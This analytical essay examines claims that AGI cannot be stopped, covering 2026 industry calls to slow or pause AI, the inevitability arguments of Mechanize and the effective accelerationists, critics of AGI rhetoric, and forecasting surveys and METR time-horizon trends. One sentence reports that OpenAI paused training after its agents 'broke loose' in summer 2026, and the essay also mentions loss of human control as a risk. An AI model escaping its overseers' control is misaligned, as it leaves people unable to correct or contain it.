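Anthropic's public position shifted during 2026. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They expected that Anthropic would join a pause if the other leading developers also stopped and everyone could verify it. They warned that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly carried on could inherit the lead. Still, they did not regard a verified pause as "necessarily impossible in principle", and they cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, while cautioning that such arrangements took decades to build. January's essay had treated the lack of enforcement as a reason to give up on stopping, but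 Favaro and Clark treated it as a problem to work on and promised research on it.

Amodei himself asked for new government powers in the middle of the year. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that independent testers should examine every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's deployment, and it should also be able to reverse a release. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aircraft.

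Amodei's proposal falls well short of a halt. Aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft without stopping anyone from designing a more powerful one. Similarly, companies could go on training more capable models, including AGI, and could sell any that passed the tests. Losing sales might slow a company down, but the proposal is not meant to prevent AGI, so it is compatible with his belief that nobody can. He thought the most powerful systems might one day, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, which he did not describe.

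In July he signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", along with more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down, but it does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan they did not want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

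By September Amodei had called for a global slowdown of AI development in an essay, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He argued that safety measures needed time to catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He also described the exponential growth of AI as a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

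This is hard to reconcile with January's essay, but does not directly contradict it, because slowing development is different from halting it and Amodei had already accepted a slight slowdown. But in January he planned for democracies to be more careful while staying ahead of authoritarian states. A global slowdown would have to include those states, so asking for one makes little sense unless he now thinks it might work. He could still believe that AGI will eventually be built whatever anyone does.

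Other industry leaders moved in the same direction. Altman, who had said in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible, told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused its own model training after its agents broke loose that summer. A leading developer can evidently pause when it wants to, but that doesn't necessarily slow other developers.

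Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refused to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He said that a pause would be useless unless the whole world joined, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. He also feared that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, and that a lone programmer might afterwards be able to build what had once needed a data centre. These are objections to pauses that cover only some countries or do not restrict chips. According to Stewart, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that coordinating a slowdown would be very difficult but good if it could work. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he, Altman and Amodei had called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI. Hinton had already gone further by signing the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

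The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. But the American government has authority over American companies and could make them pause. Bessent means that pausing alone would be disastrous, which is a judgement about what the United States should do. As for a joint pause with China, he only predicts that China would refuse. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who grasps how much is at stake.

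### Mechanize: unstoppable and welcome

Amodei regards the pressure to build AI as a trap, but the founders of Mechanize see it as a reason to get started. Their essay, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), is mainly about the full automation of work, which would require both AGI and capable robots. It makes all three of the claims that people tend to confuse, and it is clear enough to analyze step by step.

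| Step in the argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. AI agents that replace workers will come, because they are far more useful than tools that assist workers | Forecast, worded as unstoppability |
| 2. Humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, "regardless of what choices we make now" | Unstoppability |
| 3. Inventors and civilisations with no contact arrive at the same technologies | Evidence for a forecast |
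| 4. Governments failed to hold back nuclear weapons, the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption | Evidence for unstoppability |
| 5. Attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick, overwhelming advantages, though people may be able to delay it | Unstoppability |
| 6. AI offers such advantages, so any nation that refuses it will fall far behind | Forecast |
| 7. AI that replaces workers will probably be far more competitive than AI that assists them | Forecast |
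| 8. Its creation is therefore inevitable | Unstoppability |
| 9. The benefits will probably far exceed the costs, so people should hurry | Endorsement |
| 10. Engineers should join Mechanize | Endorsement |

The evidence in step 3 resembles Heilbroner's from 1967. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that there was first enough computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-4 around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later. These cases suggest that inventions tend to follow quickly once they become possible. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone or GPT-4, so in the weighted sum such cases are evidence about the chance of AGI if nobody interferes,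 and they show little about its chance under a halt.

Step 4 is more relevant, since it concerns attempts to interfere. Even if all the examples are sound, which is open to dispute, the argument has to explain both them and the cases where restraint worked. The authors try to do this. They say that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job about as cheaply, whereas nothing can replace nuclear weapons. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

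The resulting rule is much narrower than the essay's title suggests. Under this rule, people can refuse technologies that have good substitutes or whose benefits come slowly, but not those with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages. The argument depends on whether AGI belongs in the second group. It clearly does if its makers can control it. If they can't, and it would destroy whoever built it, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it offers no advantage to anyone who understands the danger. A government could accept the essay's account of history and still deny that the rule covers AGI.

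The argument moves from forecast to inevitability in a single sentence: AIs that fully replace human labour "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". The example given for the first half is cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a good reason to expect companies to prefer robots where the law allows them. But the sentence goes from "likely" to "inevitable", and competitiveness alone cannot justify that change. A factory that dumps its waste in a river is more competitive than one that pays to treat it, yet inspectors can still make dumping rare. Only the general rule in step 5 could justify the change, so the claim that full automation is inevitable is no better supported than that rule.

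The authors also describe the future as "already written", yet close by inviting readers to help "accelerate the inevitable". These claims are in tension, but they need not contradict each other, because the authors allow that people affect the timing, though not the outcome. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop, and say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it.

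But if Héroult would have found the process in the same year without Hall, then Hall's work brought cheap aluminium forward by months at most, and the same evidence suggests that Mechanize will not bring automation forward by much either. If a small company can make a worthwhile difference to the date, then governments acting together could presumably delay it by more. Mechanize has good reason to care about the date, since it hopes that automation will produce cures for people alive today, but people who fear AGI have just as much reason to value a delay.

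Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is inevitable and that it is good. They say that someone could accept the first claim and still want to delay automation, and they reply that it would bring vast material abundance, medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. A reader who rejected everything they say about history could still find this persuasive. But their reply is brief, and the only cost they discuss is that human labour would lose its importance. They do not mention that people might lose control of the machines. The claim of inevitability also makes their case easier, because if automation cannot be prevented, they need only show that sooner is better than later.

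### Effective accelerationism: unstoppable by natural law

Effective accelerationists give an even broader reason for thinking that AGI cannot be stopped. Their movement began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who at first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its founding texts draw on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter supplied with a steady flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of it. The accelerationists extend this idea from living cells to civilisations. They argue that societies that capture more energy grow and outlast others, and that intelligence helps them capture it, so the universe favours ever more intelligence. In their view, building AI follows the "will of the universe". They use the word "technocapital" for technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process, in which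 profits pay for better machines and better machines earn more profits. This process is the unstoppable engine in the manifesto that Lovely quotes.

Thermodynamics can't support a conclusion as specific as the claim that AGI cannot be stopped. Under the second law, the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system never decreases. The sun will keep dispersing energy whether or not anyone on Earth builds a data centre, and a forest fire disperses energy without any intelligence. England's hypothesis, even if correct, describes a broad tendency and doesn't predict which structures will form on a given planet or when. Enforcing a ban on AGI would not violate any law of physics.

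The idea of technocapital is more plausible, because competition does push companies and states towards powerful technologies. But this argument is the milder, competitive form of technological determinism. It doesn't rely on physics, and it doesn't settle whether all the competitors could stop together.

The accelerationists also reach the endorsement claim differently from Mechanize. Barnett and colleagues list benefits that a reader can weigh against the harms. The accelerationists appeal to the will of the universe, treating the direction of events as itself a reason to help those events along. But ageing is as much a thermodynamic process as growth, and nobody concludes from this that doctors should speed it up.

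## The critics' view that predictions of AGI make it seem inevitable

Some critics worry more about how constant predictions of AGI affect the public than about whether the predictions are accurate. They argue that when executives, investors and campaigners keep saying AGI is on its way, the public stops noticing that particular people are choosing to build it and paying for the work. In their view, people then ask how to prepare for AGI, as they would for an eclipse, instead of whether to build it. Many of these critics also doubt that AGI is near, but their main argument doesn't depend on that.

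### The decisions behind the forecast

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, made this argument in a 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI. It wrote that talk of AGI gives discussions of AI a "veneer of inevitability", because people assume that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. This gives governments an excuse to ignore the AI systems that already affect their citizens. The institute says the US government was helping to drive the race under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, by pushing American companies ahead with investment, executive powers and a reluctance to regulate.

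If the race depends on government help, then governments affect how fast it goes. But companies might carry on with private money if that help stopped, so this doesn't show that governments could prevent AGI by withdrawing their help.

The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. But this counts a hoped-for benefit as certain. Someone who thought AGI had a 20% chance of solving climate change should count only a fifth of that benefit against the pollution from the data centres.

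In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes how a prediction of AGI can gather support, a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their own companies. Other kinds of AI research lose staff and funding, and the future comes to resemble the prediction because people acted on it. He doesn't measure these effects, and it would take experiments and historical evidence to show whether people respond to predictions in this way.

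His most important claim is that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. This would matter even for a sound forecast, if it rests largely on a guess that people will not impose a halt. If opponents give up after hearing the forecast, a halt becomes even less likely, and a halt is the main thing that could have proved the forecast wrong.

The AI Now Institute also worries about who gets to decide. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. When the subject is AGI, engineers are treated as the experts on medicine, schools and work, while workers are treated only as people the change will happen to. This complaint about power could be justified whether AGI arrives in two years or never.

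Both sources add that the forecasts suit the people who make them. O'Sullivan notes that researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. He thinks a date five to 20 years away is convenient for companies because it is near enough to attract investment and far enough to postpone accountability. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed by its own standards after the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI.

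These are reasons to check the forecasts carefully, but they don't show that the forecasts are wrong. An umbrella seller has an interest in predicting rain, but it may still rain. Today's forecasts are also based on systems that can do far more than those of the 1960s or the 1980s.

### Where the goal came from

The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whom Google forced out after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, argue that the goal of building AGI came from a group of related ideologies. They summarise this view on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to enhance or surpass human beings, expect machines to become more intelligent than people, or try to do good by careful calculation, often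 with the far future in mind.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They argue that the same prejudices survive among people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, they also object to trying to build a safe system whose uses nobody has defined.

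This history matters to the argument about inevitability because it shows the part that particular people played. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres recounts that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis then followed Thiel back to his mansion and asked for money to start DeepMind, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Torres writes that without the conference, DeepMind might not have got started, or at least not when it did.

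There is good evidence that a few people affected when the race began, but others might have started it later. The fact that people chose to start it also doesn't mean they can still choose to end it. Settlers chose to release rabbits in Australia, for example, and nobody has managed to get rid of them since.

The origins of a goal don't settle whether it is a good one, because an idea with shameful origins can still be useful. Gebru and Torres's case therefore also depends on their claim that AI companies are building systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. That is an argument against building AGI the way these companies are doing it, and it could be sound even if nobody could stop them.

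### Bender's objection to the word "AI"

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues more fundamentally, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the term "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, though people often sell AI as an inevitable technology that is already here or nearly here. On her account, it was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project because they needed one label for a variety of problems and wanted to distance themselves from the rival field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, match photographs of faces and produce text. She argues that giving these programs one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn to do anything.

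Bender thinks fluent language strengthens the illusion. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions, as a psychotherapist might. He expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender argues that people can only make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, and that they do the same with today's chatbots, though these have no mind.

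If she is right, the sentence "AI is coming" is too unclear to be true or false. This is a fair objection to anyone who forecasts AGI without defining it. But she also says that discussions of AI need a working definition for the purpose at hand, and forecasters can supply one. OpenAI, for example, has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People could argue about how to measure that, but they could tell whether a system was doing most people's jobs without first settling what intelligence is or whether the system has a mind.

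Bender also argues that the systems people call AI are separate tools, each built for a particular purpose. That is true of a program that predicts protein shapes, but a single large language model can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, tasks that once needed separate programs.

Bender's objection that "AGI" has no definite meaning is as much a problem for opponents of AGI as for its promoters. If she is right, a law against building AGI would be as unclear as a forecast that someone will build it. Legislators would have to ban something they could identify, such as training runs above a certain size. Bender also argues against the idea that AI is a future towards which every nation must race. She calls it a colonial view, in which technology companies replace the old imperial powers as the representatives of progress. Someone could accept this second argument and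 still think that AGI has a clear enough meaning.

### What studies of speeches and essays found

Several researchers have looked for the assumption of inevitability in what industry leaders and politicians say. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. By Leach's count, 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then selected passages, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. The technology industry supplied more witnesses than any other group. Leach gives its share as "ten of sixteen participants", which doesn't match the count of 21.

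Leach found that three beliefs kept coming up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are promoting the nation's values by building it. The main examples of the second belief are these:

| Speaker | What the speaker said | What the statement claims |
|---|---|---|
| William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia | The AI genie is "already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere | Nobody can withdraw the AI that already exists |
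| Senator Cory Booker | There is "no way to put this genie in the bottle" | Nobody can reverse or contain the spread of AI |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Some experts want a pause, but "I don't think it's going to happen" | People will not pause |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI can give society time to adjust, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once | Nothing about whether anyone could stop AI |

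The two remarks about the genie come closest to the claim that AGI can't be stopped, but Dally's reasons concern algorithms that companies have already published. Someone could accept those reasons and still think governments could prevent the training of much more powerful systems.

Leach grants that Altman never says AI is inevitable, but finds the assumption "implicit throughout his testimony". Altman does leave out the option of not building it, but leaving out an option isn't the same as claiming it's impossible. He runs a company that exists to build AGI, so he probably left it out because he had already rejected it. If so, he was assuming the endorsement claim, not the unstoppability claim. Leach could still fairly object to that assumption, because senators could have asked Altman to defend it.

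Blumenthal was predicting that there would be no pause. He compared the situation to a gold rush with very few law enforcers, a problem that lawmakers can do something about. He was chairing the subcommittee, so he was partly predicting what his own institution would do. A legislator who says that a pause won't happen, without saying whether he would vote for one, makes a decision sound like a prediction. This supports the critics better than Leach's reading that Blumenthal believed AI to be inevitable.

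Leach also accuses the industry of contradicting itself by calling AI unstoppable but so fragile that strict rules would stunt it. The claims can be consistent if they are about different things. Dally, for example, wanted to preserve the American lead, and a strict American law might end that lead without stopping AI elsewhere.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) examined just two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words). Barkett read each closely and compared them using critical discourse analysis, which studies how wording and omissions support some people's power. Barkett concluded that both men present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman, for instance, lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and says that the path to the Intelligence Age "is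 paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path leads to a place that exists whether or not anyone walks there. Altman also sums up years of disputed research and enormous investment as "deep learning worked", which leaves out the decisions people made.

Barkett's best evidence is that the essays never mention a future in which AGI develops more slowly or other institutions are in charge of it, so readers have no argument to assess. But Barkett sometimes reads more inevitability into the essays than their words support. Altman lists human will among the things that pave the path, and people can withhold it. Barkett also relies on a passage in which Amodei says humanity was already heading toward democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI might help people get there sooner. Amodei was not writing about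 the arrival of AGI, and he expressly stopped short of calling even democracy inevitable.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed a larger sample. From 19 powerful executives and investors, Pérez-Urbina chose the seven who had written most on the subject and took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. The study looks for what Pérez-Urbina calls the "techno-supremacy doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted this doctrine, counted them per 1,000 words and gave the more important kinds double weight. Each text then received two scores:

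Adherence = pro − anti

Balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

A text with a pro score of 10 and an anti score of 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A balance of 0 means the text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

The scores varied widely, from the investor Marc Andreessen's one-sided praise of technology to a speech by Amodei that scored strongly against the doctrine. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to it over time. Ten of the 14 texts combined a vision of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. But Pérez-Urbina used the same label for sentences that call technology the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress. Someone can think that technology is the main cause of progress without thinking that any particular technology is bound to come, so the count doesn't show how many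 of the texts treat AGI as inevitable.

Barkett puts Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* among the texts that make AGI seem inevitable, while Pérez-Urbina uses it as an example of a milder optimism that challenges the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. They may both be partly right. Amodei can think both that AGI is sure to come and that whether it does any good depends on what people choose, which is roughly what he meant in 2025 when he said that people could steer the bus but not stop it.

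Close reading can show which options a writer mentions and whether anyone in the text appears to be making decisions, but not what the writer believes or what readers conclude. Barkett says that the method doesn't establish how audiences receive the essays, and Pérez-Urbina doesn't claim to have measured their effects on society.

Leach comes closer to measuring an effect, because the senators both heard testimony and spoke themselves. In the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet do so. In the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". This fits Leach's argument that senators often repeated the industry's hopes without its qualifications, although Blumenthal could have picked up the idea anywhere. The evidence about inevitability is weaker. Booker used the genie metaphor in the first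 hearing and Dally used it in the third, so Booker can't have learned it from Dally's testimony.

### From a date to a destiny

O'Sullivan also treats everyone who predicts a date for AGI as if they thought it inevitable. He begins with the prediction that AGI will arrive in five to 20 years, then says that "this rhetoric of inevitability" pervades Silicon Valley. But a forecaster who gives those dates may still think that a treaty would prevent AGI. O'Sullivan adds that executives declare AGI to be coming whether we like it or not, but he doesn't name any. He could have cited, for example, the founders of Mechanize, who say so outright.

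The critics reasonably answer that the effect of a statement matters more than its literal content. If a doctor tells a patient "you have six months", the patient may refuse a treatment that could have helped, even though the doctor only meant to give a forecast. Similarly, people who keep hearing that AGI is five years away may conclude that opposing it is pointless, whatever the speaker meant.

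But this answer means the critics need evidence about how forecasts affect listeners, which an analysis of the speaker's words can't provide. Forecasts may also have the opposite effect. Campaigners for a prohibition on superintelligence cite forecasts that it is less than ten years away because they expect these to alarm people into acting. And even if a forecast does discourage people, it may still be accurate. The doctor in the example should still tell the patient about the illness and explain the assumptions behind the six-month estimate.

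O'Sullivan says nothing about the technological future is inevitable except further change, and he wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI research. Like Lovely, he still has to show that governments could agree on them. He also says his proposals aren't about whether AGI arrives. That is true of his proposal to give workers a say over the software that manages them, but how much people should give up to limit dangerous research depends partly on what that research is likely to produce.

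### Whether warnings belong with the hype

The AI Now Institute calls the promises of AI's promoters and the warnings of people who fear extinction "twin myths". It says both make flawed systems look all-powerful and worth investing in. Warnings also encourage the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, and they reduce the debate to whether to speed up or slow down. O'Sullivan thinks the warnings distract from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant digital surveillance. He notes that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models.

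Torres argues that no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI than the people they call "doomers". Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century, yet he invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and announced his own AI company four months later. According to Torres, many doomers believe someone will build AGI eventually, so it might as well be them.

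That explanation fits badly with the rest of the article, where Torres says doomers want to pause or ban AGI research. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty, enforced if necessary by air strikes on illegal data centres, so he can't think governments are powerless to prevent AGI. The explanation fits people who founded AI companies much better than it fits Yudkowsky, but Torres uses the same name for both. Some people, including Yudkowsky, have also changed their minds. In 2001 he started a mailing list whose topics included ways to accelerate the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to redesign itself.

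Torres could reply that what matters is these people's effect on the race, whatever they believed. There is fairly strong evidence that they affected it, but they did so in different ways. Tallinn sped up AGI with his money, which he could have invested without ever mentioning extinction. Yudkowsky is a better example of the influence of talk, because Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This suggests that talking about AGI led some people to try to build it. It doesn't show that anyone came to think AGI was inevitable, and a person who did think so would have had less reason to start a company to build it.

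Torres also writes that the race has gained so much momentum that it "appears impossible to stop", but ends the article by saying what to do if we want to stop it. Anyone applying Leach's method would have to list this article among the texts that make AGI seem inevitable.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres's grouping treats people who share the premises of a debate as if they agreed about the answer. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Brennan accepts that they share some unusual premises, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, and that the term "TESCREAL" can help outsiders notice these premises. But Brennan points out that Republicans and Democrats also share premises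 that would astonish a medieval peasant, including the idea that citizens should elect their leaders.

Torres has argued that effective altruists, many of whom fear AGI, and effective accelerationists have more or less identical visions of the future. There is some truth in this, since Nate Soares, for example, also wants superintelligence eventually, if it is aligned. But he and the accelerationists disagree about whether anyone should build it now and whether governments could stop it. Critics who reject the shared vision can reasonably group them together, but they can't reasonably accuse both of making AGI seem unstoppable, because Soares is asking governments to stop it.

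Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky is therefore closer to Torres than to Andreessen on what governments should do now. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for being willing to risk war to enforce a ban, but Brennan doesn't see how anyone could enforce Torres's moratorium without some threat of military force.

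## What forecasts of AGI assume about human decisions

O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute complain that forecasts of AGI hide the decisions its arrival depends on. How far this is true depends on what the forecasters were asked. Some assume there will be no halt and so give a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if the assumption is true. Others average over a possible halt by guessing how likely it is and how much difference it would make, as in the weighted sum. Others leave it out, usually by extending a trend without considering what people did to produce it. In each case, readers can't tell from the published date alone what would happen under a halt.

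### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by Katja Grace's AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as being achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks such as sitting on a jury, where being human is an advantage. They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answers of 1,714 people gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, answers to the same question had put those probabilities at 2029 and 2060.

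The 2047 date is therefore conditional, but it is unclear whether a halt would count as a disruption. A ban on large training runs wouldn't affect most scientific activity, and its supporters wouldn't call it negative. The published figure combines answers from respondents who may have read the condition differently. Those who took "disruption" to mean a world war or a pandemic may have allowed for a ban in their forecasts, while others may have assumed that nothing would stop AI research.

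If every respondent assumed there would be no halt, but there is a 20% chance of one before 2047, then the overall chance of HLMI by that year is 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × the chance of HLMI under a halt. That last chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, which puts the total between 40% and 60%. The survey had no question about the chance of HLMI under a halt.

The instruction about feasibility excludes decisions about deployment from the forecast. If machines could do every job but every country forbade companies to use them, HLMI would still have arrived. A ban on deployment alone would change the date only if it discouraged companies from developing the machines.

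The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitations did not mention risk and that 15% of those invited took part, which she considers normal or high for such a survey. But she says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

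Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts to make the same assumption about disruption in an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median answer was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace ran her survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote the FAQ. She has kept the questions almost identical from year to year, so newer dates from her surveys would depend on the same assumption.

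### The 2026 expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to two questions about AGI, collected in April and May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all.

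Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

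Panelists answer the second question on the assumption that AGI arrives, whereas AI Impacts asked people to assume that science continues. A panelist who thinks governments may well ban AGI for the rest of the century can therefore still answer "2050". That belief lowers the panelist's answer to the first question, about whether AGI will arrive, but need not affect the date. The 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive also combines different reasons. Two panelists may both answer 80%, one because the technology might not work and the other because a treaty might prevent it.

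The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, a condition people leave out when they quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI will probably exist. The experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so combining the medians gives an overall chance by 2050 of about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. On the same condition, they put a 75% chance on AGI by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

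The institute's definition also requires the system to be "commercially available", so AGI would not have arrived if a laboratory had a system that met the other criteria but the law forbade anyone to sell it. A ban on deployment could therefore prevent AGI as the institute defines it but not HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

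Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has a long-running question about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The question includes no assumption about policy, so forecasters have to allow for regulation, war, a halt and anything else that might affect the date. This makes it the closest of these questions to the forecast claim. However, a change in the answer is hard to interpret. If the median date moved back by five years, forecasters might now expect a treaty, or a new model might have disappointed them. The question also depends on a public announcement, so a halt that only drove developers into secrecy could look successful for years.

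Journalists tend to leave out these conditions when they report the results. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* described AGI as "a matter of when, not if", based on an analysis of about 8,600 predictions. But people who doubt that AGI will come seldom name a year, so a collection of predicted dates is poor evidence that AGI is certain.

### METR's time-horizon trend

Many forecasts that AGI will come within a few years rely on METR's measurements. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

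In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. People who extend the trend use this formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the time horizon is now 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year and reaches a working month, roughly 167 hours, in nine or ten months. If it doubles every seven months, as METR's researchers had found for 2019 to 2025, this would take about a year and a half.

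The formula has no term for human decisions, although they produced every measurement behind it. Investors paid for chips, companies trained models on them, and governments allowed it. Anyone who extends the curve assumes that they will all continue much as before. That is often reasonable for the next few months, because companies have already bought the chips. But past measurements can't show whether a halt tomorrow would stop progress or have no effect, because they would be the same in either case.

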